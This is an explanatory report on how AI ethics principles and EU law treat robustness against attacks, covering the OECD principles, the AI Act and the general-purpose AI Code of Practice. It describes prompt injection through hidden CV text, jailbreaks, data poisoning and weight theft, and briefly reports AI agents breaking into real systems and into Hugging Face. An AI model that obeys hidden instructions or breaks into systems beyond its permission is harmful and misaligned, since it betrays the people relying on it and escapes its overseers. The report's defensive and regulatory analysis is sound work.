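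Resistance to attack doesn't make a system safe by itself, since a dosing program that nobody can tamper with may still have learned the wrong doses. Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google Brain, nevertheless saw security techniques as a route to safety. In an interview for Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that if a method stops even a malicious attacker from making an AI do something undesirable, the AI is even less likely to do it unprompted. The two loss formulas partly support this, because a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss. But the guarantee covers only the changes that testers assumed an attacker could make, so a sign classifier that withstands every possible sticker may still fail in snow.

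### The Asilomar, OECD and UNESCO texts

Researchers grouped hacking with malfunction early in the debate over AI principles. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference that year, and 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed them. The first few principles, which concern research, include the question of how to make AI do what people want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked". Under Principle 6, systems should stay safe and secure for as long as they run, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Principle 9 gives designers and builders some responsibility for misuse, which is one answer to the locksmith objection, although it doesn't specify how large their share is.

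The researchers Conn interviewed disagreed about the word "verifiably". John Havens, of the engineering association IEEE, thought it critical, because two people who disagree about what "safe and secure" means can still go through the same checklist. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, replied, in effect, that it depends on the checklist. Mathematical proof might be impossible, he said, and measures that only make a good outcome likely might not be enough when there is a small risk of catastrophe. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, doubted that existing methods of proof would scale up to learned behaviour.

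Governments took up the idea in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, and non-members can also adhere to the recommendation. Under principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle. They should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" and should not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". A system that works properly only when nobody misuses it therefore falls short of the principle.

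The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* defines robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. EU law uses the word more narrowly. The OECD treats robustness, security and safety as linked because poor digital security can make a car or a home appliance physically dangerous.

The OECD revised its AI Principles in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. As Giardini and Fritz show in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (2024), the revision added security risks to principle 1.4, which had previously mentioned only safety risks. It also expanded the part about overriding, repairing or shutting down a system that risks causing undue harm, measures that matter once an attack has succeeded. Principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, now includes safeguards against intentional and unintentional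 misuse.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, distinguished safety from security more sharply in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It calls unwanted harms "safety risks" and vulnerabilities to attack "security risks", and wants people to avoid, prevent and eliminate both throughout a system's life. A vulnerability harms nobody until someone exploits it, so treating it alongside actual harm makes sense only if we assume someone eventually will.

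Eliminating vulnerabilities is also a much stricter requirement than avoiding unreasonable risks. No developer of language models can currently meet it, because the models take instructions and data through a single channel. The only remedy UNESCO names in the same paragraph is better access to good training data, with privacy protections. Good data should reduce errors, but it would do little against a supplier who hides instructions in a document.

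Other organisations have passed the principle on to people who only use AI. In its *Ethical principles*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments, divides the principle into resilience to failure and resilience to cyberattack. It advises parliaments to make sure their data teams and security experts can communicate quickly, and to prepare both to prevent attacks and to restore systems after them.

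### What the reviews counted

Hundreds of other organisations have published AI principles, and several research groups have tried to count what is in them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 88 per cent of them published after 2016, and sorted their contents under eleven ethical principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Security came up mostly under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm (60 documents), and as data security under privacy (47 documents), rather than as a separate principle.

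Those 60 documents do not all call for resistance to attack, because Jobin and colleagues put safety, precaution and bodily integrity under the same heading, and many of the references were general. Jobin and colleagues cite only six documents that discuss specific risks, including intentional misuse through cyberwarfare and malicious hacking.

*Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (Ryan and Stahl, 2020) compiles the instructions given in 91 guidelines. Those on security include advice to build protection into a system's architecture, test the system before use and guard it against attacks, as well as a request that security researchers disclose the flaws they discover. Like Jobin and colleagues, Ryan and Stahl put security under non-maleficence, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because they took the sub-categories and 82 of the 91 guidelines from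 the earlier review.

The largest of these reviews, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023; preprint 2022), covers 200 documents drawn from two public collections and a web search. It reports that 78 per cent of them contained a principle of "reliability/safety/security/trustworthiness". Private companies advocated this principle more often than any other, in 87.5 per cent of their documents. The preprint also describes two smaller reviews. Fjeld and colleagues found safety and security in 81 per cent of 36 documents, while Hagendorff, who examined 21, listed the misuse of AI among the subjects that got too little attention.

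The high percentages are compatible with Hagendorff's complaint, because a company that promises "trustworthy AI" without mentioning attackers still counts towards the 78 per cent. The share of documents that deal with attacks is probably a good deal lower. The reviews show that organisations often mention security and that most connect it with preventing harm, but they can't show that any system became harder to attack. Of the 200 documents, 98 per cent offered only soft law, and little more than half defined the technology they covered.

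### A means to other values, or a requirement of its own?

Tuovinen and Halunen examined several well-known sets of principles and concluded that security is usually an "enabling requirement", meaning that people need it to protect something else, most obviously privacy or physical safety. Fairness can depend on security too, since an attacker could poison a hiring program's training data to make it discriminate. On this view, several ethical principles, perhaps all of them, require security, but security alone doesn't guarantee any of them.

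The EU's expert group on AI consulted the public on its draft guidelines in the winter of 2018–19. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, however, wrote in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group* that robustness and safety "work best as stand-alone requirements". They argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was reliable and resilient to attack, and also safe for its users and surroundings. They added that robustness and safety each have an extensive field of study.

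The two views differ less than they seem to. A bridge has to withstand attack because people walk across it, so the example fits the idea of security as a means quite well. Avin and Belfield were mainly advising on how to draw up a list of requirements, and that advice is reasonable. If security is a sub-heading under harm, a team may think it has finished once the system passes its accident tests. A separate heading makes it more likely that someone will be responsible for the work that only security needs. Avin and Belfield suggested red teaming, in which authorised testers act as attackers, and tools that generate adversarial data automatically.

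A separate heading for security can also mislead a team. Tuovinen and Halunen point out that companies traditionally understand security as protecting their own assets, whereas ethics guidelines treat it as a duty to the people a system affects. Unless it keeps asking whom the security is for, a team told only to maximise security might guard the model's weights against thieves and neglect the customers whose files its chatbot can read.

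### Is more security always better?

If the duty to resist attack comes from the duty to prevent harm, it should weaken wherever resistance does harm. Tuovinen and Halunen discuss several cases where it arguably does. Researchers have defeated face recognition with 3D-printed spectacle frames and with stickers on a hat or the face. The operator of a camera network would see a person wearing such frames as an attacker, but the wearer may only want to cross a square unrecorded, and can argue that they are opting out of data collection they never consented to.

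But the frames would work just as well for a wanted robber, and the $77 million tax fraud in China shows how much criminals can gain by beating face recognition. A manufacturer can't fix the weakness only for robbers. It is better to ask whether the cameras should be there. UNESCO opposes any use of AI for mass surveillance, and if a system shouldn't run at all, strengthening it only makes it do harm more reliably. Police who run a limited system under democratic supervision have a much better claim to protection.

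Nightshade, the tool artists use to poison their own pictures, raises a similar conflict over training data. Tuovinen and Halunen report that its inventors see it as a way to correct an imbalance of power, because developers who ignore requests not to copy artists' work face no consequences. Tuovinen and Halunen argue that artists have no obligation to cooperate with such copying, even if it turns out to be lawful, for instance under the American doctrine of fair use.

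The artists can't control who trains on a poisoned picture, however. It might harm a university group that received the collection second-hand, or innocent users of the finished image generator. But developers can easily protect themselves by licensing the pictures or leaving them out, a defence most victims of poisoning lack. The artists' case is therefore fairly strong as long as the worst result is a bad picture. It would be far weaker if the same images trained a system that reads X-rays.

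Explaining an AI system's decisions can help attackers as well as honest users. If a bank tells people why it refused them a loan, fraudsters also learn what to change on the next application. Tuovinen and Halunen cite research which found that methods for explaining AI decisions make it easier to degrade a system's performance or infer sensitive information from it. They see this more as a reason to defend explainable systems with particular care than as a trade-off.

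UNESCO accepts that transparency may need balancing against safety and security, but it also wants people to be able to learn the reasons for decisions that affect their rights. The bank can meet both aims to a fair extent by giving each applicant the reasons for their own refusal and limiting how many applications one person may submit. Keeping the whole model secret is harder to justify on security grounds, because it also shuts out people who would find and report its flaws.

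Outside testers run a legal risk. To find out whether a chatbot leaks payroll files, a tester has to try to make it leak them, which may look exactly like attempted theft in the operator's records. Calo and colleagues warned that a broad definition of hacking could deter such work. Ryan and Stahl found guidance that outside auditors should be able to report harmful effects without fear of threats from the developer, but ethical guidance doesn't protect anyone in court. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts.

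Wider protection carries two risks. Criminals can read published flaws too, and well-meant testing can harm outsiders, as several AI companies found in 2026 when their models broke into real systems. To address the first risk, Avin and Belfield proposed borrowing a practice from ordinary computer security, in which the tester reports a flaw to the affected company in confidence and publishes it only after the company has had a chance to develop a patch. This practice suits AI less well, since the repair may mean retraining a model, and the flaw may survive the retraining, as some backdoors do. Limiting harm to outsiders requires conditions on the protection, such as a duty to stop at the first sign of a real victim.

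### Five points that a requirement should settle

Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines differ over what their principles mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to carry them out. Thirteen of the 84 documents didn't specify an audience. Two companies can therefore both promise secure AI but owe their customers quite different things. To compare such promises, it helps to check whether each requirement specifies who must protect what, against which attacker and to what level, and what evidence would show they had done so.

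"The chatbot should be secure" doesn't specify who must prevent which attacks, or how often an attack may succeed. A fuller requirement might be that the employer must prevent a person who can email documents to the company, but has no login, from making the chatbot send payroll files outside. In trials by independent testers before launch, such attacks would have to succeed no more than once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor could check this requirement, and a critic could dispute it. At that success rate, a supplier who sends 1,000 doctored documents has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if attempts are independent, so the critic would probably ask for a stricter limit.

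The table applies the five points to the OECD's principle, read together with the rest of its recommendation.

| Point | What the OECD asks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Everyone with an active role in the system's life, according to that role | How the laboratory, the software firm and the employer divide the work |
| Against which attacker | Foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" | What the attacker knows and can reach |
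| To protect what | Appropriate functioning, safety and security | Whose interests come first if they conflict |
| To what level | No "unreasonable" risk | Any measure of what is reasonable |
| Shown by what evidence | Traceable records and systematic risk management | Whether anyone must test the system by attacking it |

Much depends on what counts as "foreseeable". Prompt injection clearly does, since developers have known about it for years, but it is less clear whether a weakness that researchers have described only in theory also counts. "Unreasonable" is just as open to interpretation. The OECD explains that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must work out how far these laws apply to AI. Such laws are more helpful for judging a car that injures its driver than a chatbot that leaks payroll files.

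In 2024 the OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4, on robustness, to principle 1.5, on accountability. The OECD asks people to consider the principles as a whole, so both duties still apply, but anyone who reads only the principle on robustness will no longer find anything about evidence. Traceability records cover a system's data, processes and decisions. They help investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards, but they don't show in advance that the system would resist one. The Asilomar signatories came closer to asking for such proof with the words "verifiably so".

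The vagueness is partly deliberate. OECD recommendations aren't legally binding, though the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to follow them. The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field, and a limit of one successful attack in 1,000 attempts might have been outdated within a year. National governments are supposed to supply the detail.

Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024), in *AI Robustness, Security and Safety*, compared AI rules around the world and found that governments apply principle 1.4 through a "patchwork" of rules on system safety, data security, testing and licensing, as well as outright prohibitions. Even governments that imposed the same kind of requirement differed in the details. A firm that sells one chatbot in several countries therefore has to check the rules in each.

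## What does the EU require of high-risk AI systems?

In 2019, a group of experts wrote voluntary guidelines on trustworthy AI for the European Union. In 2024, the EU adopted the AI Act, which authorities can enforce with fines. The Act covers fewer systems than the guidelines and, read literally, fewer attackers.

### The 2019 guidelines and their checklist

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). One of the guidelines' seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety". Avin and Belfield had wanted robustness and safety to stand alone. The group kept them separate from values such as privacy and fairness but put the two under one heading.

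That requirement has four parts: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. On the first, the experts want developers to protect AI systems against weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, for example by hacking. Attackers may target the data (poisoning), the model (leakage of its details) or the underlying software and hardware. Developers should also consider, and take steps to prevent, abuse by malicious people and dual use, where a tool built for a harmless purpose also serves a harmful one.

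All of this applies whether or not the abuser has permission to use the system. The developer should anticipate both the employee who jailbreaks the company chatbot and the one who uses it to write phishing emails.

The guidelines came with a trial checklist, which PANELFIT, a European data-protection project, adapted for organisations handling personal data. PANELFIT's *Checklist* has five items on attack. Developers should have assessed possible attacks, considered different kinds of vulnerability, put protective measures in place and checked how the system behaves in unexpected situations. The last item concerns dual use, and its suggested precautions include not publishing the research or not deploying the system. For the fallback plan, developers should also have considered "accidental or malicious misuse" and whether to buy insurance.

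Organisations tested the checklist between June and December 2019, and the experts interviewed fifty companies about it. The final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), is more technical. Developers now have to consider data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion by name, though the definition given for model inversion, "infer the model parameters", describes what most security researchers would call model extraction. Other questions cover red-teaming, cybersecurity certification and how long the developer will supply security updates.

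The questions on attack no longer mention dual use. Malicious use still appears in a general question about the effects of threats and, under general safety, in a question about whether the developer assessed the risk. But the introduction to the requirement warns of other agents, "human or artificial", that may interact with a system in an adversarial way. In 2020 artificial adversaries were mostly a theoretical worry, but OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face.

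ALTAI helps a team notice that it never thought about poisoning, but it is of little use to a buyer comparing two products. A developer can answer yes to "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" after an afternoon of testing or after three months of work by hired specialists, and does not have to report what the testers found. The experts disclaim any guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

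### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It treats AI much as EU law treats products that could injure someone. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the Act, describes the law's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Most of the demanding duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, who must assess their product against the Act's requirements and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

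A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III to the Act lists such uses, including employment screening, credit scoring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices are. Software that reads X-rays will often fall into this group.

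The company chatbot that answers questions about parental leave fits neither annex, so the Act's articles on robustness and cybersecurity don't apply to its provider, even though a supplier might be able to steal payroll files through it. Other rules may apply, including the data protection rules and, for the laboratory that trained the underlying model, the Act's separate duties on general-purpose models. The 2019 guidelines cover both the chatbot and the X-ray software.

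### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The main provision on attacks is Article 15 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*). Article 15(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. That paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity, although the words "any other relevant performance metrics" could cover it.

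Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. From this alone, an employer could learn how often a screening tool errs but not how often an attack on it succeeds. Article 13, on transparency, fills this gap by requiring the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

Article 15(4) covers accidents. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within them or their surroundings, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The draft quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) simply required systems to "be resilient" to errors. The final wording allows for imperfect systems, but it may also be stricter, since a provider who could have done more has arguably not made the system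 as resilient as possible.

Under Article 15(4), providers may achieve this robustness with backups or fail-safe plans. Backups protect better against chance faults than against attackers. The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after release. If a tool that screens applicants learns from its own past choices, it can reinforce an early preference for graduates of one university. Providers must eliminate such feedback loops or reduce the risk as far as possible. Users can also corrupt a system with malicious feedback, as they did with the chatbot Tay.

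Article 15(5) deals with attacks. A high-risk system must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through weaknesses in the system. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must also include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of problems:

- data poisoning
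- model poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The last item on the list is a weakness rather than an attack, and it is hard to say what it adds. Prompt injection isn't listed, unsurprisingly, because the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before chatbots became popular. It fits fairly well under adversarial examples if a model that follows a stranger's instructions counts as making a mistake. The list isn't exhaustive, because the Act only specifies what the solutions "shall include".

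A provider that tries to block attacks but has no way of detecting a successful one meets only part of the requirement. A successful attack doesn't prove that the provider broke the law if its defences were appropriate and it detected and dealt with the attack.

"Where appropriate" could be read as letting a provider skip a defence because the attack can't happen or would do no harm in its system, or because no defence works very well, as with prompt injection. The text favours the first reading, since it ties the solutions to circumstances and risks and doesn't mention how difficult the defence is. If an attack is both likely and harmful and no defence is good enough, perhaps the provider shouldn't sell the system for that use.

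The summary at the top of the Commission's page may mislead readers who stop there. It says providers should take measures to prevent cyber-attacks, but leaves out the rule's reference to unauthorised third parties and the qualifier "where appropriate". A note under the summary warns that it isn't legally binding.

### The split between robustness and cybersecurity

The Act thus separates faults from attacks, which the 2019 experts had put under one heading. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2024) examine these provisions together with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of a system's performance. They also identify shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those machine learning researchers use.

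Their conclusion suggests that the split depends more on the cause of a disruption than on its effect, and a provider often doesn't know the cause. Article 15(4) would apply if a tired worker mislabelled the 200 stop signs, and Article 15(5) would apply if an attacker did it to poison the training data. A provider has to satisfy both paragraphs anyway, so the uncertainty matters little during development. It could matter more afterwards, when an investigator has to decide which standard the system failed to meet.

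The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, published a report on the cybersecurity requirement in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. The centre stresses that the requirement applies to the whole AI system, not only to the model. A provider can therefore make up for some of a model's weaknesses with controls elsewhere, such as a person who approves each payment. The centre calls for a security risk assessment of the whole system and continuous work on its security. It accepts that known methods of securing models have limits, and that some newer kinds of model may not be ready for high-risk uses unless other safeguards compensate.

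### Foreseeable misuse under Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system, a continuous process of finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must evaluate the risks that may emerge when people use a system as intended and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave and how the system interacts with other systems, whether or not those use AI.

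The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does not exclude malicious use. For example, a recruiter who gets a screening tool to mark down applicants with foreign names is misusing it, and a provider can easily foresee that someone will try this.

The Act is less clear about whether providers must also reduce the risks of misuse, but the more sensible reading is that they must. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include misuse under point (b). There would also be little reason to evaluate a risk that nobody had to reduce. A provider could still argue that evaluation is enough, because Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use.

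Article 9 still covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, and the remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable", initially by the provider. The 2019 experts had asked developers to prevent and mitigate abuse without either limit.

### Is a user who jailbreaks a system a third party?

Suppose a recruiter with a valid login jailbreaks the screening tool into revealing how it scored other departments' applicants. Whether Article 15(5) covers this depends on the meaning of "unauthorised third parties". In ordinary legal language a third party is someone outside a relationship, and the recruiter works for the deployer, which has a contract with the provider. The Act's preamble uses similar wording, "malicious third parties", and so does the 2026 regulation that amended the Act.

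*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) favours a broader interpretation of Article 15, under which robustness includes continuing to work as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around the safeguards. However, the words "users or" are not in Article 15(5), and adding them to "third parties" suggests that users are not third parties.

A better argument for including the recruiter relies on the word "unauthorised". The recruiter has permission to use the tool but not to change its behaviour by exploiting a flaw, so a recruiter who does this is as unauthorised as a stranger. American lawyers have had much the same dispute over jailbreaking and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the argument makes the word "third" in "third parties" redundant, and courts don't usually assume that legislators add redundant words.

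The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems at any level of risk. It also covers systems that weren't built for this purpose if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, which describes many jailbreaks.

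The legislators may have deliberately left users who defeat safeguards out of Article 15(5), since they mention such users elsewhere. They may also regard circumvention as an ordinary kind of foreseeable misuse, which would strengthen the case for dealing with jailbreaks under Article 9. On the present wording, the recruiter probably isn't a third party, but the provider has to reduce the risk anyway.

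Under another 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The manufacturer's declaration has to cover those requirements specifically. But if jailbreaks by authorised users fall under Article 9, even a valid declaration doesn't show that the system meets the requirements that apply to them.

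### Who decides what is "appropriate"?

The law firm Lewis Silkin observed in 2024 that the Act barely explains the attacks it names or which measures may be "appropriate". It recommended starting with NIST's work on adversarial machine learning, testing regularly and keeping careful records. It added that the records may not fully protect an organisation against attacks but will help it show that it took appropriate measures. This is sound advice for a client, but it also shows how a duty to resist attacks can become one of documenting efforts.

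The EU intends harmonised standards to show providers how to meet its requirements. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and following them is voluntary. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to such a standard, a provider who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the provider complies with the duties the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282.

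Work on the standards for the Act has run late, and the Digital Omnibus gives this delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (July 2026) describes the extra time as a chance for the standardisation committee to publish the standards. So at that point providers had no European cybersecurity standard for AI that could give them the presumption of conformity.

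Even a finished standard may not settle how robust a system must be. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, it is very uncertain how detailed the standards will be, and the Act's own provisions on robustness are still not specific enough. Providers could follow a standard that lists the steps of a security process and still not know whether one successful attack in 100 is acceptable.

### When the duties apply

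The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, moved both dates. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The amended Article 113 and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give the same new dates:

| Systems | Articles 9 and 15 apply from |
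|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age, but systems for private buyers have no such deadline.

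This gives providers a reason to release a system before the deadline and then leave its design alone, which is bad for security. That incentive is much stronger if a major security improvement counts as a significant change, because a provider would then take on all the new duties by rebuilding a weak system and none by leaving it as it is.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add matching safety requirements to the separate law on machines, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

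### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants. One applicant sends a CV with text that is invisible to human readers but tells the model to rate the candidate highly. The tool is an Annex III system, the software firm that sells it is the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

Article 15(5) fits this case better than American computer crime law would. The applicant has every right to send a CV and bypasses no access restriction, but Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's outputs by exploiting a weakness, which is what the applicant is doing. The applicant is also a third party on any reading, since they belong to neither the software firm nor the employer.

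Some similar cases are harder to classify. An applicant who copies phrases from the job advertisement into a visible list of skills may also raise their score, but applicants are supposed to tailor their CVs. Another applicant may have used a template with leftover invisible text, such as advice to stress one's leadership experience. If the model treats that advice as an instruction, the result is the same as in the attack, but no one intended an attack. The provider then has to look to Article 15(4), which covers errors and inconsistencies.

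Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set themselves in advance. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the legal duties into questions that providers of LLM recruitment tools should ask: which numerical indicators they used for cybersecurity, which thresholds mark an appropriate level, and what limitations their measures have.

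Suppose the provider accepts a 5 per cent success rate for hidden instructions. An employer receives 2,000 applications, and 20 of them contain such instructions. On average, one of those 20 gets an undeserved place near the top, and an honest applicant moves down. If 500 employers use the tool in the same way, about 500 applicants benefit from cheating in each round of hiring, though each employer may find its one error tolerable beside the mistakes that tired recruiters make. The success rate would also rise, because applicants would share the wording that worked.

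The provider can do much to protect the system even if the model is imperfect. It can have the software read only what a person would see on the page, warn the recruiter when a file contains invisible text, and keep a record so that the employer can redo a ranking later. Together, these measures help to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, as Article 15(5) requires. The Joint Research Centre favoured this approach, in which controls in the system make up for weaknesses in the model.

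The recruitment checklist also covers whether cybersecurity measures affect the Act's other requirements. A filter that rejected every CV with invisible text would be simple and effective, but it could discriminate against blind applicants by shutting them out, because well-made documents often contain hidden descriptions for people who use screen readers. Warning a recruiter is safer than automatic rejection, if the recruiter has time to check the CV.

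The provider has none of these duties under the Act until 2 December 2027, and a tool already on sale by then may stay exempt afterwards if it is unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already applies and requires suitable security for personal data, including the data in CVs. PANELFIT's *Resilience to attack and security* advises organisations to limit access to models and training data, because insiders as well as outsiders could exploit a leak. Such security measures help if the hidden instructions ask for other applicants' details, but it is less clear that they help an honest candidate who was ranked too low.

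### The five points

| Point | 2019 guidelines and ALTAI | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers and deployers of any AI system, voluntarily | Mainly the provider, by law |
| Against which attacker | Any adversary or malicious person | Unauthorised third parties, with foreseeable misuse by others under Article 9 |
| To protect what | The system, its data and the people it could harm | The system's use, outputs and performance, as well as health, safety and fundamental rights |
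| To what level | Not stated | "Appropriate", with an acceptable remaining risk |
| Shown by what evidence | The developer's own answers | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and technical documentation |

The provider controls most of the evidence for the last row of the table, which looks like the law's biggest advance. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require a check by an outside body. The firm that sells the CV tool chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the tests and declares that its product complies. Authorities can demand the documentation afterwards, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

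*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, suggests methods for checking compliance with the Act's requirements. For resilience and reliability, these include stress testing, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberately introducing faults in a realistic setting. These methods mainly test for accidents, and a CV tool could pass all three and still obey hidden instructions. An employer could compare the security figures in two tools' instructions for use, but without a common set of test attacks, a lower figure might only mean that the provider's testers had tried less hard.

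## What does the EU require of general-purpose models?

The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. The provider of a CV-ranking tool knows roughly who will use it and can guess how they might abuse it. A laboratory that trains a large language model can't do this, because the same model may help one customer find a flaw in their own software and another break into somebody else's. According to *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the EU first planned to regulate only applications of AI. Lawmakers added rules for the underlying models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, after ChatGPT launched in 2022.

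Hacking is also more dangerous when a model has many uses. A stolen CV-ranking tool can only rank CVs, but someone who steals the weights of a leading language model can use all its abilities without the laboratory's filters or the risk of losing their account, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Stealing the weights is therefore one way to misuse the model, and the EU's rules deal with theft and misuse together.

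### Article 55

The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for treating a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

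All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four more duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red teaming), to find and reduce systemic risks
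- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The word "use" in Article 55 covers misuse by customers, including those who break no restriction. But the article does little to protect an employer whose chatbot sends payroll files to a dishonest supplier, because one such leak is hardly a systemic risk. The rules for high-risk systems don't cover the chatbot either.

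### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't explain what counts as adequate. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code's safety chapter is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

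A company that signs must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each, it must define measurable levels of capability and describe the safeguards that each level requires. It may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case people get around the safeguards. It must justify both its levels and its judgement to the AI Office.

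### Safeguards against misuse

Signatories' safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and Samwald and colleagues give jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. A customer who uses a valid account for either therefore counts as an attacker, though it is doubtful that they would under Article 15(5).

The suggested safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and giving access only to vetted users. They fail in different ways. A jailbreak may get past a refusal, but it can extract less from a model that was not trained on the dangerous material. Vetting depends on the company knowing who its customers are.

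Safeguards can also be too broad. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question about a virus, and a model that refuses both is no help to the researcher. The chapter encourages methods that reduce the danger without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities, but notes that these take more effort.

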